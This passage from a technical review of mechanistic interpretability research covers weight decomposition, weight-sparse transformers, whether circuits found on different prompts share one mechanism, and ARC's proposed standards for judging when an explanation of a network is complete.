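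This strict condition rules out a set of components that has a separate component for every text in the training data, each giving the right output for its own text. The network would need only one component for each text, but the set would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The set fails the condition because leaving in the components for other texts would disturb the output.

The condition also matters for combining explanations. If one set of components explains the output on text 1 and another explains the output on text 2, a network made of both sets should still give approximately the right output on both texts. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine local explanations until they cover the whole model, but they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough.

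Bushnaq and colleagues' own measurements give reason for doubt. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With all subcomponents in place it is 2.72, and with only the needed ones it rises to 2.94, which the original reached after about 12% of its training. A harder test is to search for combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that damage the output. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when predictions are identical, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too much to ask, since a search can exploit rare and irrelevant noise, but they would like more robustness than they have.

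The method gave a clearer result for attention, which ordinary virtual weights leave out. The score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query weights and one from the key weights. Each pair has a fixed strength at each distance between the tokens, so the explanation includes position. One pair is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in several heads of the same layer. When the researchers removed its contribution from the scores, those heads stopped attending to recent tokens. They still needed data to determine whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

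MLP layers remain difficult. The subcomponents are parts of the original weights, so their outputs still combine in the original neurons, where the effect of one subcomponent can depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used gradients on particular inputs to draw their circuits, and they describe the resulting explanations as incomplete. They have only begun to study how subcomponents interact at the neurons.

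A global explanation should let researchers predict the effect of changing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent involved in completing emoticons and edited it by hand to make the model write "o" after symbols such as a colon. The edit worked, but had some side effects on other text. A conventional method, which trained a small addition to the weights on 947 examples, had fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they picked a favourable case.

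A way to split up weights with fewer resources is to approximate each matrix by the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for already trained models. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders and similar methods used, and its circuits for specific tasks had fewer connections.

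Yan and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 400 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but they replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices after training the nonzero values further. They also tried the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on single matrices, but its original form was not accurate enough there to compare circuits fairly. Each unit has few connections, but these lead to individual neurons or dimensions of the residual stream, which may have no clear meaning.

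### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also train a new model whose connections are easier to follow. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

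They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task.

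The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. It has 12 nodes, such as single neurons, and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it promotes the matching mark.

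The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that a researcher could find such a circuit from the weights alone, without starting from a task. But six channels in a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description add another 1,217.

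Even so, the researchers could use the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. To measure how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. With two opening brackets, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. The model should therefore lose track of the nesting in long lists, and it did, even with the rest of the network in place. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar mechanism.

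The method is unlikely to work for the most capable models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to match the activations of existing ordinary models. In two examples, they changed a meaningful signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary one. This had the expected effect, but they call these results preliminary.

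A circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do on other inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one explanation that holds across all the text a model learned from. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions and keep working on new text.

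| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. Most nonzero weights had none, even in models trained to be easy to interpret. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For instance, one weight in the sparse story model mattered mostly near words like "called" and "shouted", but its contribution there remains unexplained.

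## Whether many single-prompt explanations add up to one mechanism

A researcher can trace many prompts and look for what the traces have in common, instead of starting from the weights. For example, a circuit for the sentence about Mary and John explains why GPT-2 Small names Mary as the person who gets the bag. The researcher needs evidence that the same mechanism operates in other sentences to claim that the model always works out the recipient this way, but circuits for different sentences usually differ.

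Most studies of this problem use coarser circuits than attribution graphs, made up of whole attention heads and MLP layers of the original model. To find a circuit, a program runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted copy of the prompt that lacks the clue to the answer. The most direct method replaces the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from the corrupted run, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. Researchers usually combine results from hundreds of prompts and report a single circuit for the whole task.

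### Why circuits can differ

When two kinds of prompt lead to different circuits, the model may be using a different mechanism for each. It may also be using one mechanism that the circuits describe in different ways, or the discovery method may be noisy and return a different circuit on every run.

The last two can occur together. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information, so either is enough, and the program drops any head whose removal changes the output by less than 0.010. On one batch of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.009, so the program drops A. It must then keep B, and the circuit contains only B. On another batch, removing A changes the output by 0.011, so the program keeps A and can drop B. The two circuits share no heads, although the model did the same thing on both batches.

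To tell the cases apart, a researcher can repeat the search on one kind of prompt, and test each circuit on the other kind:

| | Repeated searches on one kind of prompt | A circuit tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanisms | Give similar circuits | Fails |
| One mechanism, different descriptions | May give different circuits | Works |
| Noise | Give circuits that differ as much as those for different prompts | Works about as well as on its own kind |

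### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran these tests on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was sequence copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model had to predict the target. The corrupted version of each prompt replaced the repeated words with random ones.

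The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words of matching lengths, and a control condition with words from all four. For each model and condition, they ran the search three times with new prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. They also measured how often each circuit gave the right answer while the rest of the model used activations from the corrupted prompt.

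| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and this gap is statistically reliable in every model. But in the largest model, circuits from two searches on the same band have an overlap of only 0.385, so most of the difference between circuits from different bands is noise. A circuit does nearly as well on other bands as on its own.

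These averages obscure a difference by direction in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. This is compatible with one mechanism, but a circuit for common words alone would give an incomplete account of how this model copies rare ones.

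Combining the circuits gives stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections common to all five conditions involve most of the heads known to copy sequences, such as induction heads.

The researchers also started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those they call specific to one band, and measured the rise in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others. However, in all five models the rise on that band equals the whole gap in accuracy between the common connections and the full circuit. This suggests that the added set included everything outside the common core, not just the connections unique to one band. If so, the result largely repeats the accuracy comparison in the table.

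In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with the stream from another and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the replacement worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the test is better evidence that the model stores answers in a common format than that it computes them in the same way.

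A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is convincing only if it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. In six models, switching off attention heads damaged the copying but left the memorised answers intact, while switching off MLP layers did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not contribute to the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it may miss subtler differences in a language model.

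A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results. Circuits from different bands worked on each other's prompts, and circuits did slightly but reliably better on their own band's prompts in only one of the five models.

The main evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thus that circuits keep working when the words become rarer or more common, and this was tested in two simple tasks and one family of models. The copying task was also a favourable case, because Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it as having only one mechanism. They claim only that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, not that every difference between circuits is unimportant.

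### Changing the sentence

The circuit for Mary and John is a harder case, because researchers have proposed a specific algorithm for it, which finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on sentences where this algorithm should fail. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John then gives someone a drink. Both names appear twice, so the algorithm would discard both, but GPT-2 Small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

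Surprisingly, the known circuit did better on such sentences than the model it was supposed to explain. The scores are the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This happens because researchers test a circuit by replacing every signal outside it with an average. In the original prompts only John appeared twice, so the circuit kept just one route into the heads that detect repeated names, the route from the second "John". On the new prompts, which also repeat "Mary", those heads received no signal from the second "Mary", so they could only flag John, and the circuit answered "Mary". In the full model the heads respond to both repetitions, and the model is less certain.

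A circuit can therefore succeed on new prompts for a reason that does not apply to the model, so it is safer to compare the circuit's output with the model's than with the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. They concluded that the circuit generalises well by adding connections from additional tokens.

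Circuits can differ even when they use all the same heads, though. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that circuits for this task cluster by prompt format. The order of the names matters most in GPT-2 Small, while the wording matters most in a Pythia model. In GPT-2, the same head can perform the same function using different incoming signals, depending on the order of the names.

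In a broader comparison, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that circuits often fail to carry over to related variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They then found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. A circuit failed if it did clearly worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit.

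| Task | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row agrees with the copying results of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The second row includes large failures. With eight objects in eight boxes, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model.

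In most pairs only one circuit carries over. This is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only share some parts. Circuit size probably does not explain the asymmetry, since Rai and colleagues compared circuits that each contained 5% of a model's connections. They accounted for chance variation in the test prompts but not for differences between repeated circuit searches, so noise in the discovery method may explain some of the smaller failures.

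They also showed that averaging over prompts can hide the problem. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, so the two tasks clearly need different circuits. But a circuit found using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It was mostly a union of the two separate circuits. A single circuit that works on every prompt in a dataset may therefore contain several mechanisms.

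To avoid this, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered on each one before searching for circuits. The grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit carried over. In the other pairs, it was not consistently better than a random split.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more pessimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They reduced the noise between repeated searches by scoring connections better, but the circuits still differed between sentence templates. For GPT-2 Small's choice of singular or plural verbs, the templates formed two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Because the number of templates is unlimited, they suspect that nobody can find a complete circuit for such a task.

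Wu and colleagues base their argument mainly on overlap, which Bayat Makou and colleagues show is an unreliable guide. An overlap near zero is harder to dismiss than one of 0.37, but without tests across templates it could still reflect redundant routes. However, Wu and colleagues describe one case where the difference affected behaviour. They used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

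A circuit that recurs across prompts may be too general to explain how a model does a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were highly consistent within most tasks, but switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as switching off another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

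### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Circuits made of features have a version of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and checked whether any feature was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even less general.

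This is an example of feature splitting, where a transcoder has several narrow features instead of the one broad feature a researcher expected. The narrow features may correspond to real differences, such as different contexts that call for "during". But how finely the feature splits depends partly on the transcoder, and the model is the same whichever transcoder a researcher uses. Twelve graphs without a common "during" feature are therefore weak evidence for twelve mechanisms.

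Splitting can also lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, as the feature for "short" did with "starts with S". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. This feature would appear in a graph for a prompt about Chicago but not in one for a prompt about New York, even if the model treated the two cities alike. A researcher who tested the feature only on Chicago, Boston and Dallas would find no exceptions and wrongly conclude that it covers every US city.

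Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features into supernodes by hand makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features in a supernode may be active on different prompts. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active on a prompt about a war, and feature 3 on one about a meal. If a researcher groups all three into a supernode called "say 'during'", it appears in both graphs, but only because the researcher chose its members after seeing both prompts.

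A fairer test would choose the group of features using some of the prompts and then try it on new ones. The claim of a shared mechanism would fail if no feature in the group were active on a new prompt, or if the active ones received their input from quite different sources. Smaller transcoders would reduce the need for grouping, but they capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think researchers need features at several levels of generality at once, and they mention "Matryoshka" autoencoders as one proposal that may help.

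### From a sample of prompts to a general claim

Twelve prompts would have been a small sample even if one feature had been active on all of them. A mechanism that fails on 22% of prompts still has about a 5% chance of working on all twelve prompts in a random sample, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. With 200 prompts, a mechanism that fails on 1.5% of prompts has about the same chance of working on every prompt in the sample.

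This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the claim covers. If the claim is about all sentence structures, two hundred sentences that differ only in their names are closer to a single observation. Testing more of the original Mary and John prompts could not have revealed that the circuit was missing routes, because Mary never appeared twice in them. A sample needs to vary whatever might change the mechanism, including the words, their order and the position of the answer.

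Prompts that could prove a claim wrong are more useful than further prompts like those already tested. Repeating Mary's name was a good test because the proposed algorithm and the model then gave different results. A model's mistakes can also help test an explanation. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit implied that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists, and a circuit that explained only correct answers could not have passed such a test.

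Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. They also recommend testing each circuit on the prompts from every other condition, with only the selected connections carrying the original signal. Many studies also leave in the other outgoing connections of every head or layer in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, including them raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points and made an inadequate circuit look nearly perfect.

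Interventions show that a part matters, but they often don't show what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had affected their singing by disturbing regions downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a part performs and to predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

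Hu and colleagues propose generalising by looking for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsidering the level at which the explanation began. They point to studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes while the attention heads that carried it out changed. Similarly, circuits for two prompts might differ in their connections but share a mechanism at a more abstract level. They argue from past cases in neuroscience and interpretability, and give no rule for how many conditions are enough.

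A description can also stay the same across conditions because it is vague. "The model outputs the name of the person who receives the object" fits every sentence that GPT-2 Small completes correctly, whatever the model computes internally. It doesn't predict that the model becomes less certain when Mary's name appears twice, whereas "the model suppresses names that appear twice" does. An abstract account is only useful if it still makes predictions like this, and if they hold in sentences the researcher did not use to find it.

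Wu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a search will always succeed. A model may use different circuits for prompts that people regard as one task, and then there may be no shared mechanism to find. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a single mechanism by definition, and researchers would have to discover which prompts belong to it. They acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates use the same circuit, so a researcher with a new sentence would still have to run the model and check.

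## When an explanation counts as complete

A researcher may find a mechanism that works on varied prompts and passes tests in the original model, and still not know whether the explanation is complete. Researchers have proposed several conflicting standards for completeness.

Two candidate explanations of a small hypothetical network illustrate the disagreement. The network answers yes or no to each of 1,000 possible inputs, with about as many yeses as noes. The first candidate is a list of every input with its output, which is never wrong but which few people would call an explanation. The second is a short, general rule that gives the network's answer on 950 of the inputs and fails on the other 50.

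Nobody could list every possible prompt for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### The virtues of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) covers how to choose between rival explanations. An explanation must first be valid, which means it must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a causal chain without gaps and make predictions that could turn out false. Valid explanations are then compared on what philosophers call explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

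Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect about a dozen virtues of explanations from the philosophy of science and consider three the most important. An explanation should be simple, fruitful and hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts observations nobody had when they came up with it. Their example of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace Demeter with any other god and still predict one winter a year. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it also correctly predicts that the southern hemisphere has its winter at a different time.

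Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. In sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits instead of active features avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size.

They use the virtues to criticize the straightforward explanation, which is the full record of a network's computation. This record is valid, accurate and precise, but it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and makes no new predictions. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to one weight usually doesn't affect performance.

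The list of inputs and outputs is worse than the record because it names no causes, so it is not a valid mechanistic explanation. If the rule's steps correspond to steps inside the network, the rule is valid and far simpler than the record, but its 50 mistakes make it less accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, depending on what they need the explanation for. Researchers can use the virtues to compare explanations, but the virtues don't set a point at which an explanation is complete.

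### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to measure this trade-off in 2024, in work on what they call compact proofs. They trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers, and then wrote several formal proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain figure. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares these proofs by their length and by how close the proven figure comes to the true accuracy. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment.)

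One extreme is a proof that runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but is very long: with 64 possible numbers and k = 4, it has to check 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The other extreme is a one-line proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which is useless because it holds for every network.

The proofs in between use knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the network has one attention layer, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. If we ignore position, an attention score depends only on the final number and the number being attended to. A proof can check, for every combination of a final number, a larger number and a smaller number, that the larger one gets enough extra attention. That takes 64³ checks, or about 262,000, plus some to confirm that the copying works.

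Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. Compact proofs are therefore a way to grade explanations from any source. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

By this standard, our list is the proof that checks every input, with a perfect bound and the greatest possible length. The rule could lead to a much shorter proof, but that proof would also have to show, without checking every input, that the network follows the rule on 95% of them.

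A proof is difficult because it has to allow for the worst case in every part of the network that the rule leaves out. Suppose the mechanism we understand gives the right answer a lead of 5 in the logits, and 100 other interactions can each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. In the worst case they all lower it, by a total of 10, and the proof fails. If their directions are random, they typically change the lead by a total of about 1, and the right answer almost always stays ahead.

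ARC concludes that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. It explained the same transformer by estimating the leftover interactions instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they come with no guarantee. Later work has extended compact proofs to networks that learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. As of 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi knew of no way to get informative bounds for much larger models.

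### Counting surprise in bits

Compact proofs have two separate grades, length and tightness. ARC combines the corresponding grades for its own, less strict explanations into a single number, using a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The first term counts how many things in the explanation could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

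ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
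| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin flip. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The next row compares the two halves. At the first layer, whenever a signal in one half passes through a NOT gate, the corresponding signal in the other half doesn't. In later layers, either both signals pass through a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so the pattern takes 15 bits to describe. It makes corresponding signals tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer, halves at each later layer, and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of a TRUE rises from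 75% to 78.125%.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, just as "(not a) or (not b)" is the negation of "a and b". Either a statement or its negation must be true, so the circuit always outputs TRUE.

The pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits, although the final explanation depends on it. A researcher who kept only the steps that clearly reduced the total might have given up too early.

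We can be fairly sure that no explanation will bring the total surprise below 23 bits, because the circuit's designer generated the top half at random and then copied it in negated form. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This comparison is easy for a hand-built circuit but much harder for a trained network.

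The totals also depend on what we expected beforehand. ARC treats AND and OR as equally likely, so noticing the final OR adds one bit. If nine out of ten gates in such circuits were ORs, it would add only 0.15 bits.

Surprise accounting clearly separates our two candidates. Suppose the rule takes 20 bits to state:

| Candidate | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
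| List of all inputs and outputs | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule that is right 95% of the time | 20 | 286 | 306 |

The list is no better than having no explanation, because each entry costs one bit and removes one bit of surprise. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for how hard an explanation is to vary, the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, gives the same ranking if we measure both in bits.)

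The 286 bits come from not knowing which 50 inputs break the rule. Listing the exceptions would remove those bits, but the list would take about as many bits to state, so the total would hardly change. If a second mechanism accounted for all 50 exceptions and took 30 bits to state, the total would drop to 50 bits. So whether the missing 5% is a gap in the explanation depends on whether the exceptions have anything in common.

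If a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated answers, no rule will explain them better than a lookup table, so ARC accepts the table as a good enough explanation. ARC also expects that no explanation of a cryptographic hash function will do better than treating its outputs as random.

### Beating random samples

In 2025, ARC adopted a target that is easier to test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from the practical question of how often a model would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but this doesn't work for very rare events.

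An explanation can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

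ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters, but it could still just contain the average. To prevent this, ARC splits the input in two and requires the algorithm to estimate the average over one part with the other fixed at a random value, so storing a single number is no longer enough.

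The algorithm also has to be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm uses the output of 1 for those 100 inputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing it has found in the network gives a reason to expect similar outputs from them.

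This standard also allows an explanation to leave some things out. Imagine a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only 10 affect the output. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. The explanation should include that the other 90 bits don't matter. It doesn't need to explain the 49%, since the algorithm can compute that figure by trying all 1,024 combinations.

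Our list fails here whenever a network has far more possible inputs than parameters, because it is then too long. The rule is short enough but may not be very useful. If all 50 mistakes were in the same direction, an estimate based on the rule would be off by 5 percentage points. Sampling just 100 inputs typically gives an error of 5 points or less when the answers are evenly split. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the rule's mistakes would be 50,000 times as common as the event itself.

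ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, because only an algorithm has to use them. They may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An explanation could therefore be complete by this standard and still leave a researcher unable to say why the "Polish family" feature was active.

### How far the sampling target has come

ARC has met its target for one kind of network, untrained wide MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates the distribution of activations at each layer from the distribution at the layer before, without running the network on any inputs.

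If the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a deep network the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the method also tracks how far they deviate from that shape.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well at estimating the probability of rare events.

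However, random networks have no learned features or circuits to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that training can make more complicated deviations important, which the method would miss without advice about where to look. ARC's contest with the platform AIcrowd also starts with random networks. The contest page describes trained networks as "remarkably hard" and notes that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

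Finding the necessary explanations may not be feasible. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, who speaks only for himself, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a major warning sign.

Winer also describes a more fundamental obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could efficiently find an explanation by studying them, even if a short one existed. ARC therefore plans to build its explanations during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. It hopes this will take no more computation than the training itself.

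Some facts have no explanation in the weights. Researchers can't learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help by analyzing the chatbot, so ARC accepts that they have to measure this from data.

### Does the rule describe what happens inside?

A rule can predict a network's outputs, and so lower the total surprise, while being wrong about how the network computes them. Researchers test for this using the theory of causal abstraction. They match each variable in a proposed algorithm with its own group of parts in the network. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

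Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher finds some neurons that seem to hold the first sum. They then run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5, 6, where the first sum is 9. If the researcher is right, the output should change from 6 to 12. If it stays at 6, those neurons don't hold the first sum, or the network doesn't use it.

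Our list of inputs and outputs has no variables in between to swap, so it passes the test without describing the inside of the network. The 95% rule cannot pass exactly, because it gives wrong answers even without a swap. A researcher could instead report how often a swap has the predicted effect. That share could be far below 95% if the rule and the network reach the same answers by different steps.

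The test also needs a separate simplicity requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network counts as a causal model of itself, so it would pass the test perfectly as its own explanation.

For circuits, researchers have given the word "complete" a precise meaning. (It is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.) Let F measure how well a circuit C or the whole model M does a task. The circuit is complete if

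|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of parts of the circuit. In other words, damaging the circuit should have the same effect as damaging the model in the same place.

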